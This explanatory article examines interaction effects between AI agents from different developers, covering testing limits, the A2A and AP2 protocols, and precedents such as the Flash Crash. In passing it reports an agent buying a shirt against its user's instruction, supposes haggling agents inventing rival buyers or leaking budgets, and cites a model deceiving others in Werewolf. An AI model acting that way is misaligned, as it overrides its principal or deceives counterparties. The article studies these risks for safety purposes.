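# Interaction effects between AI models from different developers that no single developer can test

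## Why can no single developer test how its AI agents behave with other companies' agents?

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model (LLM), running in software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through tools such as a browser or a payment account, and observe the result. People and companies use agents for tasks that involve other companies' agents, such as buying and selling, making bookings, negotiating and dividing up work. The outcome of these interactions depends on both agents, which often come from different developers. AI safety researchers study them because harm can arise when two agents interact, even if each did well in its own developer's tests.

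A shopper who wants a used bicycle might have an AI agent haggle with the bicycle shop's agent. The two agents run on models from different AI companies, and they exchange messages until they agree on a price or give up. The company that trains the model behind an agent is the *developer*. The shop is a *deployer* because it took a finished model, wrote instructions for it (start at $80, never go below $55, offer free delivery before a discount), connected it to the stock list and the till, and put it to work. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, here the shopper or the shop, and each agent is the other's *counterparty*.

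Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to act, covers encounters with a "non-principal agent", such as an AI that negotiates for one person while Claude negotiates for another. Under it, Claude should be courteous to the other agent, need not follow its instructions, and may treat it with suspicion if it turns out to be adversarial. Claude's conduct is therefore meant to depend partly on how the other agent behaves, and a test without another agent cannot check that part.

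In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings. The agents agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when a stronger Claude model represented the seller, but on $38 when a weaker one did. Because every agent was a Claude model, Anthropic could have examined the agents on both sides of any deal. Neither developer could do this for the shopper and the bicycle shop, whose agents come from different companies.

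An *interaction effect* is an outcome that several agents produce together and that tests of each one alone do not show. Suppose a shopper's agent writes that it is "authorised" to pay $80, meaning that $80 is its limit, and the shop's agent takes the word as consent and charges the card. Neither agent broke a rule it had. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such mismatches, in which a field labelled "authorised" or "deadline", for example, means one thing to the sender and another to the receiver. Nothing flags the mismatch, because each agent carries on with its own reading. A developer that rehearsed the sale with two copies of its own agent would probably miss the problem, since copies tend to interpret words the same way.

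Interaction effects can arise even when one organisation controls every agent. In an earlier paper, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), the same group at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, looked only at such systems and wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An organisation that controls every agent can at least run them all together and watch what happens. It is unclear who could do this when the agents come from separate companies.

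### What a developer can test from outside

Developers can run some tests against rivals' models. The leading developers sell access to their models through a programming interface (an API), which lets a customer send inputs and read the outputs. This *black-box access* is enough for a developer to have its own shopping agent haggle a thousand times with a rival's model playing the shopkeeper.

OpenAI did something close to this with Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI used developer access to connect Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and sensitive material such as self-harm. Anthropic cut off that access in August 2025. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build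 competing products, training competing models on it or reverse engineering it. OpenAI responded that evaluating other companies' systems is standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Black-box safety testing therefore remained possible after the quarrel, but the tested company sets the terms and can change them. AI companies also decide who may become a customer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic's updated regional limits on the use of Claude would take effect on 12 November 2026, and that eight days later OpenAI would begin to screen outside services that give users direct access to its models.

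Developers make little visible use of the access they have. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) found almost no tests with several agents in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. The exceptions were some basic tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business contest, Vending Bench Arena. A few tests across companies exist outside the system cards. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes larger experiments with as many as 80 agents working on one project, but all of them were Claude models. The researchers expect agents in the wild to act less alike than theirs did, partly because those agents presumably "won't all be Claudes".

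### What stays out of reach

A black-box test shows only how a rival's model behaved in the conversations the tester tried. To learn why it behaved that way, or whether an untried phrase would have changed its behavior, the tester would want *white-box access*, which is the ability to read a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and internal activity, and to change the model by further training. Developers have this access to their own models and guard it from competitors. If a test with a rival's agent goes badly, the developer can retrain only its own agent. Some researchers are hopeful about AI safety largely because developers can read and retrain their models in a way that nobody can read or retrain a person. But developers can't do this with other companies' agents, so there is less reason for that hope if serious harm can arise between agents even when each developer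 has used its access to its own model well.

An outside tester who can reach a model through its interface also doesn't have the shop's agent. Anthropic's researchers distinguish agents by their context, their scaffolding (the software and tools around the model) and their underlying model, and the tester gets only the model. Under Anthropic's rules, an operator (its word for a deployer) may give Claude a persona, restrict its default behavior or expand it within limits. Claude is to assume that even the user may be unable to see those instructions. A competing developer on the other side of a sale knows even less. It can invent a shopkeeper's instructions for a test, but it has to guess the shop's real floor price, its rule about when to offer delivery and whether the agent may charge a card.

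A developer also cannot test its agents against models that other companies have not released. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic mentioned an unreleased research version of Claude that had improved a longstanding bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. That model may never negotiate a purchase with another company's agent, but other unreleased models will. Agents that a developer ships this winter will meet models that rivals release next spring, and this winter the developer can test them only against models already on sale.

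Models also change while they are on sale. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) note in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that a single over-the-air update can alter two million vehicles overnight, and they assume that developers keep their designs confidential. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which studies agents that adapt to an evaluating model's judgements, offers a tentative example for language models. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the evaluator, the effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May and in none of eight in June. The samples are small, and nobody established that a change in GPT-4o caused the difference, which would be hard for a tester who sees only outputs. Deployers can also rewrite an agent's instructions at any time without telling anyone outside.

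The hardest thing to reproduce in a test is the live mix of agents, meaning which models are trading in a given week, in what proportions, and under what instructions. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it competes for scarce slots with dozens of agents from many providers, whose strategies have since adapted. The arrival of new agents, including the tested one, is part of what changed the market. The proposed remedy of periodically recalibrating the tests helps, but a recalibrated test still reflects the market as it was on the day of recalibration.

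### How many combinations are there?

Suppose six developers each have five models in use, for a total of 30. The number of possible groups of *k* models from a set of *n* is *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!), so there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Of these, 60 join two models from the same developer and 375 join models from different developers. Each developer's models appear in 125 of those 375 pairs. The last column below gives the counts if deployers run each model under ten different sets of instructions and tools, which is surely far too few.

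| Agents in the group | Groups among 30 models | Groups with more than one developer | Groups among 300 agents (ten set-ups per model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 375 | 44,850 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 4,000 | 4,455,100 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 142,500 | about 19.6 billion |

A large developer could afford to test bare models in pairs. If the two models in each of the 375 pairs take turns as buyer and seller, and each negotiation is run 100 times because the same start can lead to different results, the total is 75,000 short negotiations. Testing becomes difficult once it has to cover set-ups and larger groups as well. Some effects appear only in large groups, so a test with one buyer and one seller would miss them. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many shopping agents switch at once to whichever seller has just cut its price. The surge in demand leads that seller to raise its price again,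 the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats.

The large number of possible agent combinations proves little by itself, because engineers usually test a sample and rely on the rest to behave similarly. That works only if one group of agents is a good guide to another. Testing one model from each developer would cut 30 models to six, but models from the same developer can behave differently. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that two Google models differed substantially in simulations of competing strategies, with Flash more aggressive and Pro more cooperative. In some comparisons, the gap between them was wider than the gap between models from different companies.

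### Who could run the joint test?

Whether a developer can test how its agents behave with other companies' agents depends on what the parties have in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels, based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent, sets the rules and can test the whole system. It may well use models from several developers, and it can then test them together more faithfully than any of those developers could. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment on agreed terms. A marketplace operator may dictate the terms, or the participants may negotiate them, as in a standing supply agreement. Nobody governs all the agents, because each organisation governs only its own. In *open environments*, no authority governs the parties.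 An agent may be unable to find out whom its counterparty represents or whether it is an AI, so distrust is the prudent default.

The bicycle sale could fall under either of the last two levels. It is federated if both agents trade on a platform whose terms bind the shopper and the shop, and open if the shopper's agent visits the shop's website without such shared terms. In either case, the developers of the two models need not be party to any agreement, because the levels describe relations among the organisations that deploy agents.

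From the federated level onward, no single participant can evaluate the system that all the agents form together, a problem the Gradient Institute group calls the *joint evaluation gap*. The gap exists because a deployer cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of another company's agent or copy that agent into its own test environment, and its logs do not link up with the other company's. A federated framework can close much of the gap, because its terms can require every member to bring its agents to a shared test environment, but in an open environment nobody can impose that requirement.

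When a joint test is impossible or the counterparties aren't known in advance, Reid and colleagues suggest that the deployer build a range of plausible counterparties, which may include copies of its own agent, and test against those. They rate this as less valid than a joint test because the result depends heavily on the tester's assumptions about how other people build and configure their agents. For example, if the tester assumes that "authorised" means an upper limit, every shopkeeper agent it builds will use the same interpretation.

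Tests with copies of the same model seem to give weaker evidence for some tasks than for others. *SocialGym* (2026) includes the party game Werewolf, in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid detection. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models and 37% against itself. Some of that gap probably reflects weaker opponents, as several of the models in the study are small. Even so, a developer that had tested only with copies would have badly underestimated how well its model deceives other models.

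*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) points the other way. It tested models on Hanabi, a game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must help one another with hints. Teams of only xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok joined between one and four o4-minis, the mixed teams scored in between, about as the same-model tests would have predicted. This is preliminary evidence from a single pairing, and older game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning did much worse with strangers than with copies of themselves. Hanabi players all want the same result, while werewolves and villagers want opposite ones. Haggling combines shared and opposing goals, since both agents want a sale but disagree about the price, so a shop can't tell from these two games which result to expect.

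## Where do agents from different companies already deal with each other?

Agents from different companies interact mainly when a consumer's agent uses a business's online service, for instance to buy something or ask a question. Long negotiations between two companies' agents still seem rare in late 2026.

### Shopping, messages and supply contracts

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Instinct buy things, write and send messages for their users. Card companies have built services for such purchases. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar writes that Mastercard's Agent Pay platform already supports buying by AI agents in travel, retail and financial planning. He also cites Visa data showing agents' transactions moving from pilots to real deployment within a year. He adds that companies still hesitate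 when the stakes are high, because nobody can reliably confirm who is behind an agent. Shikiar has an interest in this diagnosis because he runs the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys (a way to log in without a password), which is developing standards to solve the problem.

Shops are also getting their own agents. *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, September 2026) describes new agents for both shoppers and merchants.

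Personal agents have begun to message each other too. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) gives two examples from September. One user had his Instinct agent ask his sister's for her Netflix code, and another had hers contact her boyfriend's to plan a surprise. In both cases, the two agents came from the same company, but Hylak expects agents from different products to talk to each other too.

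Hylak's main concern is privacy. He would let his roommate's agent ask whether he had recently bought dish soap, but would not want it to ask about his most embarrassing purchase. His own agent needs the same list of past orders to answer either question, so a permission to read that list cannot allow one question and block the other. Hylak therefore predicts that privacy will depend less on permissions and more on the model's judgement about what to tell whom. If he is right, people will rely on judgement that only the model's developer can inspect.

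When businesses deal with each other, often only one side uses an agent. For example, Pactum's software negotiates supply terms for Walmart by chatting with the suppliers' employees. Sellers' pricing programs on online marketplaces affect one another by reacting to posted prices rather than by exchanging messages.

Reid and colleagues asked people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups how they used agents in mid-2026. Few organisations deliberately connected several agents, even internally. The main exception was coding tools, which start extra agents to work on parts of a task. Otherwise, employees' agents might encounter each other in a shared document or calendar. Companies gave their customer-facing agents narrow jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering questions from a handbook. When one of these agents passed a customer to another,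 it typically handed over the whole conversation, which made misunderstanding unlikely.

Consumers can adopt agents faster than companies can because they don't need a compliance department's approval. Agents such as OpenClaw, which pursue open-ended requests with a lot of freedom, have started to use companies' customer services. Some companies designed these services on the assumption that the customer is human. A company's agent can therefore end up dealing with a customer's agent when the company had planned and tested only for conversations with people.

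A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes more activity than Reid and colleagues do. More than 150 organisations back Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents exchange messages and tasks, and it runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Both accounts may be right. An organisation can back a standard without using it much, and some of the use consists of links between office products from ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP, which may all serve a single customer. Reid and colleagues thank only ten people for their consultation on industry practice, and companies outside that group may be further ahead. The A2A announcement gives no count of dealings between agents from different developers, which would be the most relevant figure here.

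### What does each protocol carry?

Agents from separate companies need an agreed format for their messages. Four protocols cover most of what the bicycle sale would require.

| Protocol | Links | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | An agent and its tools or databases | Requests to the tools, and their results |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | An agent and another agent | Descriptions of agents, messages and tasks |
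| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | A shopping platform and a shop | Checkout details and changes to them |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | A shopper's agent, a shop and payment companies | Signed permissions and receipts |

MCP, which Anthropic introduced, would link the shop's agent to the stock list and the till. Google launched A2A on 9 April 2025, five months after MCP, and presented it as a complement, according to Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. An agent that uses A2A publishes an *agent card*, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another company's agent can read the card, agree on a type of content to exchange and hand over a task.

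Before A2A, engineers had to write custom code to connect each new pair of agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). Linking ten frameworks to one another would have taken 45 connections, whereas with a shared protocol each framework needs only one. The protocol doesn't reduce the number of agent combinations a developer would need to test, and in practice it probably increases that number, because agents can now deal with counterparties that no engineer chose to connect.

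Google's AP2 handles permission to spend money. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that existing payment systems are designed for a person at the checkout and have little means of recording what that person allowed a program to do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* addresses this with *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate specifies what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate specifies how it may pay.

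The specification divides the work among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, a *credential provider* that supplies the means of payment, a payment processor that handles the payment for the merchant, and a *trusted surface*, which is a screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. The trusted surface must not use a language model, but the merchant and the payment companies may. Deterministic code must still do all the checking, because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker. One company may play several or all of the roles. It must then carry out all their checks, but no outsider double-checks its work.

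### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose the shopper asks her agent for a used bicycle in good condition for at most $80, then boards a flight. Her agent finds the bicycle shop through the shop's agent card. Software can check the card's format, but proving who runs the shop's agent takes a separate mechanism, and a correctly formatted card may still list bicycles the shop doesn't have.

Before the shopper leaves, her agent turns her request into limits that a computer can check, and she signs them on the trusted surface. Her signature creates two *open mandates*, which are "open" because they don't yet refer to a particular bicycle. They include the agent's public key, which lets others verify the agent's signature, so another agent cannot use the permission. They should expire as soon as the task allows. The shopper's signature proves that she approved the limits, but AP2 doesn't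 cover how the agent worked out what she wanted. If the agent left out "in good condition", the mandates would still be valid, and she would catch the mistake only by reading the screen carefully.

Even so, a mandate for one task is a clear improvement on standing permission. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The agent may hold a valid access token, a digital pass the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer sees only that the token permits a purchase, because the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider. With AP2, the retailer would also need to see a mandate for the purchase.

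The agents now haggle over the bicycle. AP2 does not check these messages, because messages before checkout fall under other protocols, which govern a message's form but not its honesty. The shop's agent can invent a rival buyer or exaggerate the bicycle's condition, and the shopper's agent can reveal her $80 limit. AP2 gives the budget some protection. The budget belongs in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider first, and agents must disclose only the parts of an open mandate that a check requires. But these rules do not cover what an agent writes while haggling.

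The two agents settle on $62 including delivery, and the shop sends a signed checkout record with the item and the price. The signature shows that the shop made this offer and that nobody has changed it since. The shopper's agent accepts by creating *closed mandates*, which refer to this one checkout, and signing them with its own key. If the shopper had stayed at her screen, she could have reviewed the checkout and signed the mandates herself.

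A *hash* ties the mandates to the checkout. It is a short string that a standard function computes from a text, and any change to the text, such as $72 instead of $62, gives a different string. If *C* is the signed checkout record and *H* is the hash function, the closed checkout mandate contains *h* = *H*(*C*). The open checkout mandate contains limits *L*₁ to *Lₙ*, each of which is either true or false of a given checkout. The shop may complete the sale only if the signatures are valid and

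*H*(*C*) = *h*, and *L*₁(*C*), …, *Lₙ*(*C*) are all true.

The payment mandate contains the same hash, so the payment companies can tie a payment to the right checkout without a copy of it. They might try to guess what the shopper bought by computing the hashes of likely checkouts. AP2 therefore requires shops to use a type of signature that includes a random element, which makes such guesses useless. For sales that run over UCP, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* also requires the checkout mandate to include the shop's full signed checkout, so that the signature on the buyer's side covers the shop's signature as well.

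This procedure would prevent confusion over whether "authorised" means a spending limit or consent to a charge. Under AP2, the shop needs a closed mandate for a specific checkout, whatever the agents wrote to each other. AP2 also requires anyone who adds a new type of limit to publish a procedure for evaluating it, so both sides should compute "at most $80" the same way. That works for prices and dates, but a procedure for evaluating "good condition" is much harder to write. Kaushik warns that without coordination, different payment protocols will also represent consent and limits differently.

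To pay, the shopper's agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks that the purchase stays within her limits and returns a payment credential. The agent then sends this credential and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop verifies the mandate and requests the money from its payment processor, which checks that the credential covers this checkout.

An agent might still try to buy two bicycles with one permission. AP2 forbids it to present an open mandate again until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. But a second shop probably couldn't know about the first sale, so this rule seems to depend on the agent following it or the credential provider noticing a violation. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover a shopping agent delegating the purchase to another agent, such as a different company's agent that specializes in used bicycles.

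Finally, the shop issues a checkout receipt, and the payment processor sends a payment receipt to the agent and the credential provider. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate, so an investigator can later match the two and establish what the user approved and what each company saw. These records don't include the haggling, so if the shop's agent promised new brakes and the signed checkout doesn't mention them, there is no trace of the promise. AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others, and who bears the loss is a legal question.

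These checks each cover one purchase. Thousands of shopping agents could rush to the same seller within a minute, or several sellers' agents could keep their prices high, and every mandate would still be valid.

### Who sets the standards?

Two organisations do most of this work, and rival companies belong to both. One is the FIDO Alliance, which handles payments and authentication. In April, it set up a working group on how agents prove their authority and began work on payment specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The specifications build on AP2 and on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a format for evidence of what a user approved. Google said in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer would keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, and members from Amazon, Google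 and Okta chair the authority group.

Other payment standards are appearing. EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, has released a draft framework for agents that pay by card. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September that the three companies were trying to make their protocols work together. If they succeed, a shop will not need a separate system for each payment company's agents.

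MCP and A2A belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source software. The Agentic AI Foundation started in late 2025 with three projects and had ten by October 2026, according to Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation*. A2A joined in August. The latest additions came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Vaughan-Nichols, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*, 2026). Rival AI companies are reportedly working together on protocols because they consider it essential that agents can communicate (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 22 November 2026).

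The rivals don't cooperate on everything. In June 2026, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and others backed Agentic Resource Discovery, a standard that helps an office application find and use a company's AI tools. 李 reported in *谷歌微软联手推新协议，传统科技巨头借标准战围堵Anthropic和OpenAI* that Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the first supporters. One likely reason is that each wants its own assistant, Claude or ChatGPT, to be the main way to reach those tools. Microsoft noted that the standard does not replace authentication, authorisation or an organisation's own decisions about whom to trust.

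Two of the foundation's October additions could help with testing. Hugging Face's OpenEnv gives developers a common format for the simulated environments they train agents in, and Alibaba's OpenSandbox isolates untrusted agent-written code so that it can run safely. Such tools could make it easier for several developers to test their agents together, if they agreed to.

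## What happened when earlier trading and pricing programs met untested?

Computer programs with different owners were interacting long before language models, mostly without any joint test. Two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a textbook to $23.7 million. In a much larger case, the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators responded to the crash with safeguards that could serve as a template for AI agents.

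### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the two prices and worked out the rules behind them, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

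Each rule made commercial sense. The seller profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the competition, charging $9.98 against $10, for example. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order, so it added 27% and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. Rules like these were common. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes the Financial Times on software that keeps a seller's price, for example, $1 below its rivals'.

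Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule changes the price once and then stops. When the two rules respond to each other, every round multiplies both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

If bordeebook starts at *p*₀, its price after *n* rounds is *p*₀ × 1.2684ⁿ, which doubles about every three rounds. Eisen doesn't give the starting price, but $134.97 is a reasonable guess, because bordeebook returned to that price after the climb ended. The number of rounds from there to the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

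*n* = ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 51,

or about seven weeks at one round a day. The price would have been about $1,455 after ten rounds, $15,700 after twenty and $1.8 million after forty. The starting price makes little difference: from $40, the climb takes only five more rounds. The formula also fits the prices Eisen recorded. Eight rounds from $3,536,675.57, which he saw on his second day of watching, give the peak to within $50.

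The prices could have stayed under control only if the two sellers' factors had multiplied to 1 or less, and each seller chose only one factor. If bordeebook had tested its rule against a copy of itself, the price would have risen by 61% a round, which bordeebook would surely have noticed. The same test of profnath's rule would have lowered the price by about 0.3% a round, so profnath could have run it and found nothing alarming.

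Either seller could have prevented this without a joint test by setting a maximum price in its own program, which would have stopped the climb whatever the other program did. Neither program had one, and the climb ended only when somebody apparently noticed. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in a joint report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises.

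Markets were nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The company had sold 75,000 contracts in a day once before, using some manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and that sale had taken more than five hours.

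High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms' programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little at any moment, so they soon resold the contracts. There were too few long-term buyers, so they sold largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

This reselling also affected the fund's program, which used trading volume as a sign of demand. Suppose long-term investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume then sells 900. If high-frequency traders resell each of those 10,000 contracts four times, the recorded volume is 50,000 and the program sells 4,500, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) models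 the extra volume as a geometric series, in which each round of reselling adds somewhat less than the one before.

Standing offers to buy E-minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds. In a letter to the SEC, CME described a final drop of 12.75 index points in about half a second. The last six points took five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a set level.

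That plunge triggered a safeguard called Stop Logic, which paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that Stop Logic acts when a chain of stop orders would push the price outside a preset range. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades occur. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. After the pause, the E-mini steadied and began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the market was rising.

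The shares of individual companies were still falling. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could check for faulty data or excessive risk. Pausing was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but so many firms paused together that some shares had almost no buyers left. The remaining orders in some shares were "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that met a formal duty to quote a price. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

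Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014), in an earlier version of *The Flash Crash*, examined E-mini trades by account for the day of the crash and the three days before it. Of the 15,422 accounts active on the day of the crash, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders. Their combined holdings stayed within their usual range throughout, and a reader who saw the charts without dates or prices could not pick out the day of the crash. A monitor that tracked only these holdings would therefore have raised no alarm. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders as offers to buy ran out.

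### What caused the crash?

CME Group (2010) rejected the emphasis on the fund's sale, pointing out that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline and made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants doubted the official explanation.

CME's figures are consistent with the regulators' account. The staff report also puts the fund's sales before the pause at only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. A program that sells 9% of the *previous* minute's volume will make up less than 9% of current sales when volume is rising fast. In the 13 minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts more than they bought, and long-term buyers took only about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, those buyers could have absorbed the rest. Other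 traders might have behaved differently without the fund's sale, but it was large enough to matter.

In 2015, US prosecutors also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near London. He had tried to mislead other traders about supply or demand by placing orders he planned to cancel, a practice called *spoofing*. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016) and received a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

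Sarao's guilty plea does not settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, analysed every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond and found it highly unlikely that he did. His orders were far from the current price, and imbalances between buy and sell orders that far away had almost no relation to later price movements. The paper's simulation supported the regulators' explanation that a large sale in a stressed market caused the crash. The researchers had no access to trading firms' programs, so they could not rule out that one of them reacted to distant orders.

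Another possible explanation is that arbitrage between exchanges broke down. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers suggestive evidence of this breakdown, which would have left a large seller dependent on the buyers at one exchange. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the first shares whose prices diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. The breakdown could have happened alongside the fund's sale, so the two explanations are compatible.

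Researchers may never settle the matter, because nobody can rerun the day with one program removed. Kirilenko and colleagues also report that the CFTC closed academic access to the data after they published their first results, and they doubt that anyone will ever check their findings independently. An investigation into a failure between two companies' AI agents could face the same problem. Even if both companies kept complete records, outsiders would still need the models to find out what would have happened otherwise.

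### What did regulators change?

The SEC approved *circuit breakers* within five weeks of the crash. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The rule applied to all exchanges because a pause at only one had not stopped prices falling during the crash. The New York Stock Exchange had paused trading in several falling shares, but CME Group noted that orders then went to other venues, possibly with fewer buyers, where the shares kept falling.

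A circuit breaker acts after a price has moved, whereas a *price band* blocks the trade that would move it too far. US regulators approved such bands for shares in 2012, under the name "limit up-limit down". If *R* is the share's average price over the previous five minutes and *b* is the permitted percentage, a trade at price *P* can go ahead only if

*R*(1 − *b*) ≤ *P* ≤ *R*(1 + *b*).

During most of the day, shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% below their recent average price, so a share that has averaged $40 cannot trade below $38. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Futures exchanges have similar protections. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes one that rejects orders far from the market price and another that pauses trading when prices move too far too quickly.

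The SEC also ordered a *consolidated audit trail* in 2012. Exchanges and brokers report every order for US shares and share options to one database, from its first entry to its execution or cancellation. The database should help investigators explain a crash faster than in 2010, when they took almost five months, but it cannot prevent one. It doesn't cover futures, so if another crash spread from E-mini futures to shares, investigators would still have to combine separate records.

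The European Union went further on testing with its MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018. A firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and be able to cancel all its orders at once in an emergency. Exchanges must give their members a test environment that imitates the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions. Members must certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid causing such conditions.

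Even these rules do not require firms to provide their algorithms for joint testing. A firm can test its program against simulated traders, but the program may first interact with a rival's actual program in the live market. Regulators have therefore only partly solved the problem of untested combinations, and they rely on exchanges to limit the damage.

### Did the safeguards work?

The best evidence for pauses is that the E-mini stopped falling during the crash when Stop Logic paused trading. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, each followed by a coordinated restart. But at almost the same time as the pause, the system that reported trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 began to label late reports as late. Those reports had been arriving later and later, so traders may have been looking at old prices. The labels began once the delay reached 90 seconds, and Aldrich and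 colleagues found that the recovery started immediately afterwards. They treat the labels as a preliminary explanation for the recovery and accept that the pause may still have been necessary.

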